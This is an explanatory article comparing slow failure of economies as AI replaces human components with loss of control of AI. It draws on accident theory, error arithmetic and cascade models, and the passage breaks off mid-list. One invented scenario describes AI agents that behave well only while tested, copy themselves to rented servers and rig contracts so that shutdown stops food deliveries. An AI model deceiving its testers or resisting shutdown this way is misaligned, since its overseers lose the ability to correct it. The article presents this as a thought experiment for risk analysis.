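# Slow failure of social and economic systems as AI replaces their parts, compared with loss of control of AI

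## Systems, their parts, and two kinds of AI catastrophe

Slow systemic failure is damage to an economy, a government or infrastructure that accumulates as people hand its work, piece by piece, to artificial intelligence (AI). None of the AI systems seeks power, and each may do roughly what its owner asked. The damage can build up over many years even if the final collapse takes a week. In a loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction, and people cannot correct or stop them. Neither danger requires a conscious or hostile machine, although popular accounts of AI catastrophe often start with a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*.

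Slow failure and loss of control call for partly different remedies. A dependable way to make AI systems obey would remove much of the loss-of-control problem, but it might not reduce slow failure at all, because in that case the AI systems already obey.

### The parts of a food supply

A *complex socioeconomic system* is a large arrangement of people, organisations, rules and machines whose overall behaviour depends on how the parts interact. For example, a big city's food supply involves farmers, importers, hauliers, wholesalers, supermarkets, banks and health inspectors, and no single body runs it. Whether there is bread on a given day depends on the lorry, the payment that released the flour, and the forecast the bakery used to decide how much to buy.

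A *component* is a person, team, rule or program that does one job inside the larger system, such as the buyer who orders vegetables for a supermarket chain or the program that plans delivery routes. *Substitution* means replacing a human or conventional-software component with an AI system. If the chain gives its buyer an AI tool that drafts orders, and the buyer still checks and signs them, the chain has adopted AI but has not yet substituted it for the buyer. Substitution has occurred once the tool places the orders itself and the chain leaves the buyer's post empty.

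*Coupling* is how quickly and strongly trouble in one component affects others. Shops are loosely coupled to a cannery if a warehouse holds three weeks of tinned food, because the cannery could shut down and shoppers wouldn't notice for a while. They are tightly coupled to the dairy because fresh milk can't be stored for long. Tight coupling raises the chance of a *cascade*, a chain of failures in which each one causes the next. For example, if the payment network goes down, wholesalers stop releasing goods, the lorries wait at the depot, and the meat in them spoils.

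*Resilience* is a system's ability to keep or regain its essential functions after a shock. A food supply's essential function is to feed people, so a city's food supply is resilient if people can get by on rice and tinned fish for ten days and it then recovers. Having a *fallback* helps a system stay resilient. A fallback is a working way to do the job without the AI, including people who still know how. For example, a paper map at a depot is a fallback only if someone there can plan a route with it.

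The last term is *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. The supermarket chain wants full shelves and little waste. If training instead leads its ordering system to pursue a low waste figure in the weekly report, the system may keep the shelves half empty or record spoiled stock as sold.

*How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook's short treatise on accidents in fields such as healthcare, transport and power generation, treats safety as a property of the whole system rather than of any person, device or department in it. Cook argues that a large accident requires several small faults at once, each harmless alone, and that a system in normal working order contains many such faults. Most cause no accident because workers, whom Cook calls the adaptable element of the system, notice problems early or move scarce resources to where they expect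 trouble. The treatise is about patient safety, predates the present wave of AI, and offers a practitioner's generalisations without measurements. Still, if Cook is right, the effect of replacing a worker with AI depends on more than how well the AI does the listed job, because the worker may also have been catching faults that were not part of the job description.

### Two stories about one city

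Both of these stories are invented, and both concern the same city.

In the first case, the city's supermarkets and wholesalers buy AI tools over about fifteen years. The forecasting tool predicts demand better than the planners did, and the planners leave. The purchasing tool finds the cheapest reliable supplier for each product. Several chains have bought it from the same vendor, so they end up using the same few suppliers. Stocks shrink because accurate forecasts make spare stock seem wasteful. The council replaces most of its food inspectors with a system that reads temperature sensors and is good at flagging problems. Prices fall and the companies' accounts look good, which makes it hard to object.

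Then a flood closes one port for two weeks. The shock is modest, but the city can no longer absorb it. Fifteen years earlier, buyers would have called the smaller farms, and inspectors would have gone out to check any unfamiliar produce. Those farms have since lost their contracts and closed. The purchasing tools, which have no record of a comparable flood, all bid for the same replacement shipments, and the few remaining staff have never placed an order by hand.

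The textbook chapter *Systemic Risks* describes a general pattern in which each AI system works as designed and each adopter makes a sensible choice, but the choices together produce a result nobody intended. It compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, which no single bank caused. The chapter adds that the process is hard to halt halfway because companies that do not automate risk becoming uncompetitive. A chain that had kept its planners and spare stock, for example, would have charged more for bread in each of the fifteen years before the flood.

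In the second story, the same firms hand the same work to AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, and give them accounts and the authority to sign contracts. Training has left the agents with an aim nobody chose, which is to increase the share of trade that passes through them. For some months they seem to be simply providing excellent service, because that brings in trade. Then engineers at one wholesaler notice odd contracts and retrain the agents, which behave impeccably during testing and return to their earlier behaviour afterwards. When the engineers try to shut them down, they find that the agents have copied themselves to rented servers and arranged the haulage contracts so that a shutdown stops the lorries. The city goes hungry, as in the first story, but here the agents also obstruct its recovery.

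The standard argument for expecting some capable systems to seek more resources and continued operation is that these can be useful to a system whatever its final aim. The argument does not assume malice. Sienicki and Sienicki accept it in a conditional form, in which the outcome depends on the system and the constraints around it. They reject the stronger conclusion that any AI with enough ability will inevitably try to gain power or fight off attempts to correct it.

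The main difference between the two kinds of catastrophe is that loss of control involves an AI that has its own aims and responds to countermeasures. In a slow failure, an engineer can switch off an obedient purchasing tool without resistance, but nobody is left to do the buying.

Speed only partly distinguishes the two kinds of catastrophe. Substitution takes years, because firms buy tools one budget at a time, whereas a capable agent might act within days. But the failure that follows substitution can also be sudden, as in the flood example, where shelves empty within a fortnight after fifteen years of gradual change. Visibility doesn't cleanly separate the two either. The adoption of obedient tools is on public record in published accounts and council minutes, but people overlook the danger because every entry records an improvement. Misaligned agents may hide what they are doing, but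 once they are discovered, there is little doubt that something is wrong.

In both stories, people have handed over work that matters, tight coupling and missing fallbacks make the damage worse, and the outcome depends on whether people can take the work back. Misaligned purchasing agents would have the most leverage in a city that has dismissed its buyers, so one danger can create the conditions for the other.

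### Three endpoints, and why a famine is none of them

Even if shelves stayed empty for months and many people died, that would not be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three existential endpoints that people often conflate in public debate.

- *Human extinction*: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
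- *Irreversible civilisational collapse*: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation.
- *Permanent human disempowerment*: people have permanently lost both their meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of regaining it, possibly while living in comfort.

Extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment would affect the food supply differently. Extinction would require something that also killed people in the fishing villages and on the subsistence farms that never dealt with the city's wholesalers. Irreversible collapse would require survivors everywhere to permanently lose the ability to reorganise farming and trade. Under disempowerment, the city could still eat well, but no council, court or group of shoppers could change what farmers grow or who gets it, and people would have no way to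 regain that power.

Severe disruption is not enough for any of the three, because it does not establish the reach or permanence they require. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if others survived. A collapse lasting centuries could still be recoverable, and failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Delegation is not enough either, because people often hand decisions to others and keep the power to revise the arrangement. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the existential concern is the permanent loss of that power. On their definition, people can have meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every part of an infrastructure.

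A little probability makes the gap easier to see. Let C be some specified catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation in which AI plays a causal part, and let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all three, given that C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

For illustration, if the catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and there is a 95 per cent chance of avoiding every endpoint once it has struck, the first term is 0.5 per cent. Evidence that AI could wreck food supplies across the world is a reason to raise P(C), but it does not tell us about Q. The last term covers routes that involve no such catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. Leaving that term out assumes its probability is zero. Sienicki and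 Sienicki do not estimate any of these quantities. They present the formula as a way to keep track of the probabilities, with the causal argument still to be made.

Their definitions include no numerical threshold for collapse, and they concede that it takes a moral judgement to say which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Permanence is also hard to establish, since nobody living through a collapse or a loss of influence could observe that it would last for ever. Any claim that either has become permanent, or will, has to rest on an argument about why it can't be reversed.

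### How much of the work AI already does

Many companies now use AI, but far from all. In the US Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey, 24.6 per cent of employers reported using AI in some part of the business in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share is higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the same survey and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. In Britain, the share of businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 per cent, according to Ingham (2026) in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. That result comes from 3,503 telephone interviews, conducted between January and April according to the Department for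 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026).

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on who answers the survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 18 per cent of American firms used AI, while about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Some of that gap may come from staff using tools that their employers do not count.

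Public bodies are harder to measure. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Part of the increase probably reflects better reporting, as Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a survey of 130 public-sector staff in Scotland that found AI tools in everyday use across public services, although trust averaged only 4.5 out of 10. The sample is small, but it suggests that people will rely on a tool before they trust it.

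None of this measures substitution, since a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on the same Census survey, found that 57 per cent of American firms that had adopted AI by the winter of 2025–26 used it in three or fewer business functions. When the Bureau asked firms that winter how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7 per cent reported no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years, although 69 per cent of the firms used AI.

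These answers are evidence against any claim that AI had replaced much of the workforce by early 2026. They are weaker evidence about whether AI has replaced parts of a system, because that can happen without changing headcount. For example, a retail chain might move its buyer to the marketing department and let an AI tool place the orders.

Human checking can also decline for reasons that have little to do with how good the AI is. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor them continuously. This is one official's view, and a Customs and Border Protection official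 at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop.

Slow failure on the scale of a civilisation remains a hypothesis, and no figures on AI adoption show that it has begun. But automation has been followed by local failures. Australia's Robodebt scheme replaced much of the human checking of welfare overpayments with a program that spread a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. It raised false debts against hundreds of thousands of people, and in 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. The program was ordinary software that did what its owners had specified. Cook would expect more failures of this general kind, because new technology that removes frequent small failures often makes rare large ones possible. However, Robodebt damaged one programme in one country, where courts, journalists and a public inquiry could still expose it. In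 a civilisational failure, the damage would have to spread between systems and outlast every attempt at repair, and local failures are not evidence that this would happen.

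## What changes when AI takes over one part of a system

Robodebt did harm because its program estimated people's incomes badly. But an organisation can also end up worse off when the replacement beats the old component on every measure its managers track. The replacement may put more strain on the parts around it, or the person it replaced may also have been doing work that nobody measured.

By November 2026, AI models were finding software flaws so quickly that companies could hardly keep up with the repairs. According to *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026), Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff working on them and had hired 1,000 contractors. Engineers normally test a repair before installing it, because it can break something else, but the testing had not sped up. That month, several large American banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency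 suffered outages, which a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked to botched repairs. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He still thinks the work is necessary despite the disruption, and he hopes the number of repairs will peak and then fall. If he is right, the outages are a temporary problem, but no test of how well the models find flaws would have predicted them.

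A benefits office could have the same problem. If AI clears a six-month backlog of claims in a week, the appeals staff will receive six months of appeals at about the same time.

### The substitution myth

In 1951, American researchers led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, who were considering future air traffic control, drew up eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. They rated people better at improvisation, judgement and reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and machines better at speed, routine and calculation. The list became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and many engineers read it as a procedure for splitting a job into tasks and giving each one to whichever side does it better.

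Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that dividing tasks between people and machines by "who does what" cannot work, because the important effects of automation are qualitative. Automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term *substitution myth* for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task while everything else stays the same.

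1. The procedure compares a person and a machine on a task as it stands before the change.
2. Once the machine has the task, other people have new tasks, such as preparing its inputs, watching it, and dealing with the cases it cannot handle.
3. How well the whole performs depends on those new tasks too.
4. So the comparison in step 1 cannot show whether the whole will improve.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) supports this step with a table that compares the promised benefits of automation with what happened in practice. Designers expected operators to need less knowledge, but operators needed new knowledge instead. Designers also expected automation to free people's time, but it created new mental work, often at the worst moments, and employers used any spare capacity to demand more output. The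 table gives no frequencies, though, so it doesn't show how often the problems outweigh the benefits.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate a function when a machine outperforms them at it. They object that theories of human–machine teamwork are hard to refute and give engineers no guidance on whether to automate a given function. They also note that the 1951 report itself included a warning against assuming that people could take over from a failed machine. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to stop comparing people with machines altogether, but it does not support the substitution myth, because de Winter and Dodou accept that automation changes human work, often in ways designers did not foresee.

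Parts of the list are also out of date, since machines now do much of the reasoning that Fitts's group reserved for people. Dekker and Woods's objection applies even to an excellent AI system, as long as people do some of the work around it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked what was left to do for the human operators who stood by while automatic controls ran chemical plants, power stations and aircraft.

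Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. But designers make errors too, which can be a major source of operating problems. They also automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about as a job.

The operator usually keeps two duties, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator now gets less practice. An operator who has to step in suddenly also has no time to learn what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

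Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

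Bainbridge calls it a more serious irony that the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check its decisions. He cannot follow them in real time. He can at most judge whether they look acceptable, and he has no sound basis for doing so if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, so she wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest spending on training.

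The paper is short and argues from other people's studies, and those did not all point the same way. In one, performance got worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load. In another, an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulator but not in a simple single-loop task. More recent evidence comes from a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarises. Some automated systems obscured the faults of others or counteracted the crew's attempts to recover, and crews played a central part in putting things right by reconfiguring the automation. Since the sample contains only flights on which something went wrong, it can't show whether automation makes flying safer overall. (It very probably does.)

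Bainbridge's argument about monitoring applies almost unchanged to an office, but her argument about time pressure applies less well. A caseworker who approves 200 AI decisions a day, of which 198 are right, has much the same job as a plant operator watching a dial that rarely shows a problem. But a benefits caseworker has days to reach a decision, while a plant operator may have seconds, and Bainbridge notes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed.

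### What a caseworker does besides deciding claims

The managers of an office that decides claims for housing and disability support might count decisions per day and errors found on audit. Its caseworkers also notice odd cases, use discretion, sometimes refuse improper orders, pass on bad news, and answer for what they decide, and neither figure measures this work. An AI system could do some of it, and in places do it better than they do.

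Suppose a man's claim form says he pays no rent. The form is complete and the rule is to refuse him, but the caseworker remembers that a fire closed his street last month and calls him. An AI system that sees only the form is like the literal-minded machines that, as Woods recalls, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about in 1950. Such machines act correctly for the world described in their model but operate in a different one. But the AI system can compare every file with every other, and might find forty claims that share one bank account, which a caseworker with twenty files a day would not spot. How well it handles claims depends largely on what information the office gives it and whether it is allowed to call claimants.

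Discretion is a harder case, because people use it badly as well as kindly. One caseworker accepts a late form from a woman whose son has just died. Another finds excuses for claimants who remind him of his own family. An AI system could weigh the same circumstances more evenly and record its reasons. But somebody has to authorise it to accept late forms, and the exceptions then become a policy with a visible cost. A manager who would never have heard about one late form may well object when the accounts show 5,000 of them.

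Suppose a senior official wants the office to hold back valid claims until the financial year ends. With human staff, the order has to pass through hundreds of people. Many would comply, but one of them may refuse, call the union or talk to a newspaper. Developers can train an AI system to decline unlawful instructions, and because it has no income to lose, it might refuse more reliably than a frightened clerk. But the official's department chooses the system, so if one model refuses, the department can look for another that doesn't. When every desk runs the same model, there is also no individual employee who might refuse while the others comply. The public wouldn't want a system that overrides its operators whenever it disagrees with them, though, since that comes close to loss of control.

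AI is most likely to improve a system by reporting problems that employees keep quiet about. Caseworkers learn that a new form confuses people, but they may not say so if their supervisor designed it. An AI that handles every claim could report each week which question people misread and how many lost money as a result. Someone with the authority to change the form still has to ask for the report and read it.

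Responsibility is the hardest thing to hand over to AI. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that only people answer for consequences, and only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. A tribunal can question a caseworker about a refusal, and her employer can dismiss her. An AI system may explain the refusal more fully than she would, but it has no career to lose and cannot pay compensation. The law could place liability on the supplier or on a named manager. But a manager who signs for a million decisions she has not read faces the impossible task Bainbridge described, and she is liable for the result.

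### A million claims

Invented figures can illustrate some of what an office loses when AI replaces its caseworkers. The office decides a million claims a year, and each has one right answer, to pay or to refuse. If caseworkers decide, they get 3 per cent wrong, and their errors are independent, meaning one caseworker's mistake on a claim makes it no more likely that a colleague would get the same claim wrong. If a single AI model decides, it gets only 1 per cent wrong, but its errors always fall on the same kind of claimant, such as people who live on seasonal work.

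In the first round, the caseworkers make 30,000 errors and the model makes 10,000, so by the managers' figures the model is three times as good.

The office then reviews every decision once. Assume that the reviewer decides afresh, without seeing the earlier answer, and that whenever the two answers differ the office finds out which is right. An error survives only if both answers are wrong. For two caseworkers that comes to

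1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 900.

If the same model reviews its own work, it makes the same mistake again on every claim it got wrong:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10,000.

| Who decides | Who reviews | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Different caseworker | 30,000 | 900 |
| AI model | Same AI model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI model | Caseworker | 10,000 | 300 |
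| Caseworker | AI model | 30,000 | 300 |

So the more accurate decision-maker produces the worst result on its own, and the best results come from combining it with caseworkers. A reviewer, human or not, is useful because it makes different mistakes. A second AI model would help to the extent that its errors differed from the first model's. Shared-model failure across organisations also depends mainly on whether errors overlap.

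The assumptions are generous to review. Two caseworkers would disagree on 58,200 claims, and no real office has a perfect way to settle those. If a third caseworker settles them and also gets 3 per cent wrong, that adds 1,746 errors, for a total of 2,646, which is still far below 10,000. If the model reviewed its own decisions, it would reach the same ones again, so the review would give the office no sign of trouble.

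The assumption that staff make errors independently is less secure. Caseworkers attend the same training and read the same manual, so if the manual is wrong about seasonal work, they will all make the same mistake. Suppose some share of their errors is common to all of them and survives review, while reviewers miss 3 per cent of the rest. Once that share passes about 31 per cent, the all-human office leaves more errors uncorrected than the model does. Anyone who defends human caseworkers on the ground that they make different mistakes therefore needs evidence that they do.

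The third row's figure of 300 errors also assumes a fresh and attentive caseworker. Reviewers usually see the AI's answer first, and it is correct 99 times in 100. If they come to trust it and miss half its errors, 5,000 remain. They must miss fewer than 9 per cent of its errors to do better than the all-human office's 900. The arrangement in the fourth row avoids this problem because the caseworker decides and the machine does the tedious checking, but the office still needs as many caseworkers as before.

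The total number of errors also doesn't show who is harmed. In the all-human office, a seasonal worker has the same small risk as everyone else, and one who is wronged is unlikely to be wronged again the next year. If the office has exactly 10,000 seasonal claimants, the model wrongs all of them, every year, and nobody else. That is much worse for them, but once somebody spots the pattern, a single correction can repair all 10,000 cases, whereas somebody has to find 900 scattered errors one at a time.

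### When the replaced part was software

When AI replaces a conventional program, no caseworker's judgement is lost, but the system becomes harder to check. A conventional benefits program follows fixed rules that programmers wrote, such as "refuse if weekly income is above £200", and an auditor can read that rule and test it at £199, £200 and £201. An AI model's behaviour comes from training and depends on a huge number of numerical settings, none of which is the £200 rule, so testers mostly have to try cases and see what happens. If they try 10,000 claims drawn at random and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.03 per cent, which still allows some 300 errors in a million claims. This bound no longer applies if the mix of claims changes, for instance after a factory closes.

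In return, the office gets a learned model that can read a doctor's letter or a muddled explanation of someone's rent, which fixed rules handle badly or not at all. Conventional software also has serious faults. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft shipped in July 2026 to servers in front of its office software. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it was in use around the world for more than three months before the outage that November. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

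Updates can also change which people a model's errors affect. An office that rents a model over the internet may find that the supplier has replaced it with a newer version. The new version might make 8,000 errors where the old one made 10,000, but on different people. Staff may have learned to double-check seasonal workers, and would now be checking the wrong group. Suppliers of conventional software also change things without much notice, but an engineer can look up a changed rule. The office can protect itself by insisting on a fixed version and rerunning a standard set of old claims before it accepts a new one. It will have to repeat the test whenever the supplier retires a version.

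AI-written code differs from an AI model in live use because the finished program is conventional software, with rules that anyone could read. Problems arise when nobody has read them. A human author usually remembers why an odd line is there, which helps when the program fails. *ACME*, a set of slides on automation in computer operations, makes the related point that automation turns some operators' errors into design errors, which are harder to detect and fix. Four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI code, according to a report covered by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *AI code causes real world production outages*. That figure is weak evidence of relative risk, because code written by people also causes outages. A more useful comparison would be failures per change.

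The best-known case of 2026 shows how hard it can be to say what part AI played. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. More than 22,000 users reported problems with an outage that month, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon attributed it to "a software code deployment". The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the failures. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting.

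Amazon disputed the coverage. It said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims, that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated page on an internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and classed it as a user error.

The company has an obvious interest in that description, but even if it is entirely accurate, an AI tool supplied the bad advice. An engineer reading the wiki directly might have noticed the date on the page or asked a colleague who knew it was out of date, though he might also have trusted the page. Job descriptions rarely include checking whether a page is still accurate, and here neither the tool nor the engineer did it. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure,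 had written to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements. Roytburg also notes that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, though nothing in the reporting ties those cuts to the outages. By Amazon's own account, its systems had let one team's mistake do more damage than it should have.

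## How one fault spreads through connected systems

At about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, 17 of the 22 American centres that control aircraft between airports became unstable. The government stopped departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8.15 p.m. According to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blamed about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Its early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

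The companies involved dispute the cause. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied a device that L3Harris had installed, replied that the device worked "exactly as it was configured and did not fail" (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). The head of the FAA told Congress that the trouble came from installing a new router on a flawed fibre line (AP, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026). By both L3Harris's account and the FAA's, at least two factors combined to stop the country's flights.

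### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents like this however careful their operators are. These systems are *interactively complex*: their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. They are also *tightly coupled*, so a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

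His main example was the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a fault in a secondary cooling circuit led the reactor to shut down automatically, and a relief valve then failed to close, as Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA* recounts. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Coolant escaped through the open valve while the operators, who could not inspect the core directly, cut back the emergency water because another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much.

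In Perrow's scheme, a university is complex but loosely coupled, since two departments can quarrel without stopping any lectures. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are simple enough to follow. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, which creates a dilemma about who should be in charge. Staff on site need freedom to improvise when parts interact in surprising ways, but tight coupling requires a rehearsed response under central direction. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

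Perrow's classification of technologies did not include AI. The software designer Alan Chan, whom Reason cites, argues that AI tends to make the systems it is added to more complex and more tightly coupled, partly because designers may not learn which features matter until after an accident. For instance, a program told to maximise a factory's output would keep no reserve stock. But AI can also loosen coupling. A buyer whose software can find forty alternative suppliers in a minute depends less on any one of them than a buyer who knows only three.

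The main objection to Perrow is that some organisations run dangerous, complicated operations for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers. On the carriers, they found constant training, several people checking the same thing, and authority that shifted from rank to expertise when work became intense. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The researchers thought an organisation could resolve Perrow's dilemma in practice by centralising its values and training and letting people on the spot decide.

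Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-accidents, some during the Cuban missile crisis, behind a safety record that looked excellent from outside. He concluded that Perrow's more pessimistic theory fitted this history better. Perrow's theory is hard to test, though, because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and people are tempted to call a system complex once it has failed.

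Still, the Berkeley studies show that good management can make accidents much rarer, though they give less reason to expect this in an economy. An aircraft carrier has one captain, a large training budget and no competitor that will undercut it, and a pilot who misses a landing can usually go round again. A food supply has no one person in charge and no large training budget, and its firms can be undercut by competitors. Whether it gets a second chance after a failure depends on how much spare stock those firms have kept.

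### From five failures to twenty-five

The simplest model of a cascade treats it like a family tree. Suppose that each failed component threatens 4 others that depend on it, and that each of those fails with probability 0.20. The mean number of further failures that one failure directly causes is

m = 4 × 0.20 = 0.8.

Those failures cause 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more on average, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

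1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

If the probability rises to 0.24, m becomes 0.96 and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. At 0.25, m reaches 1 and the expected total becomes infinite. At probabilities above 0.25, a cascade can go on without limit, but at 0.30 about 60 per cent of cascades still die out.

A rise from 0.20 to 0.24 would be hard for any one firm to notice. Even at 0.24, about a third of first failures would cause no others (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33), and most incidents would still look minor.

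In this model, more reliable components can also make a system less reliable. Suppose a system has ten first failures a year and a probability of spread of 0.20, which leads to 50 failures in total. AI then halves the number of first failures, but firms also cut their spare stock, which raises the probability to 0.24. The five remaining first failures now lead to 125 in total. AI would have to cut first failures to two a year to bring the total back to 50.

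The model's most important omission is repair. If staff fix half of the failed components before the trouble reaches anything that depends on them, m falls from 0.96 to 0.48, and the expected total falls from 25 to about 1.9. This is why a fallback matters so much near the threshold, and why losing the people who can make repairs could do more damage than a small increase in faults. The model also assumes that the system never runs out of components and that no two failures threaten the same one, but real firms have a limited number of customers, who can sometimes switch suppliers.

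The model also leaves out the load that a failed component shifts onto the others. The Microsoft email outage of 12 November 2026, which began with the faulty July fix, is an example. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers would have handled the load without the hidden defect. Once servers locked up, the service automatically redistributed traffic, which probably increased the load on the rest. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers on the affected gateway were unresponsive, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). The disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

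### Two network models

Duncan Watts's *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002) describes a network of components linked at random, with an average of z links each. Each component has a threshold φ and fails once at least that fraction of its neighbours has failed.

Take φ = 0.18. A firm with five suppliers fails after losing one, because 1/5 is 0.20. A firm with six suppliers survives the loss of one, because 1/6 is about 0.17. Watts calls a component *vulnerable* if a single failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. A very small shock can spread across a large network only if

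Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z,

where pₖ is the share of components with k links, ρₖ is the probability that a component with k links is vulnerable, and the sum runs over all values of k. Dividing both sides by z turns this into the branching condition m > 1, applied to vulnerable components.

With φ = 0.18, large cascades are possible when components have between 1 and about 5.8 links on average. With fewer links, the network is split into small, separate groups, so a failure can't spread far. With more, most components have enough other neighbours to survive the failure of one. Near the upper limit, large cascades are rare but reach almost the whole connected network. Such a network could absorb many small shocks and then collapse after one that looked no different.

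Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, modelled two networks that depend on each other. Their motivating case was the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which power station shutdowns disabled parts of the communication network that controlled the grid, causing more power stations to fail. In the model, each node has one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

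1. An accident removes some nodes from A.
2. Their partners in B fail.
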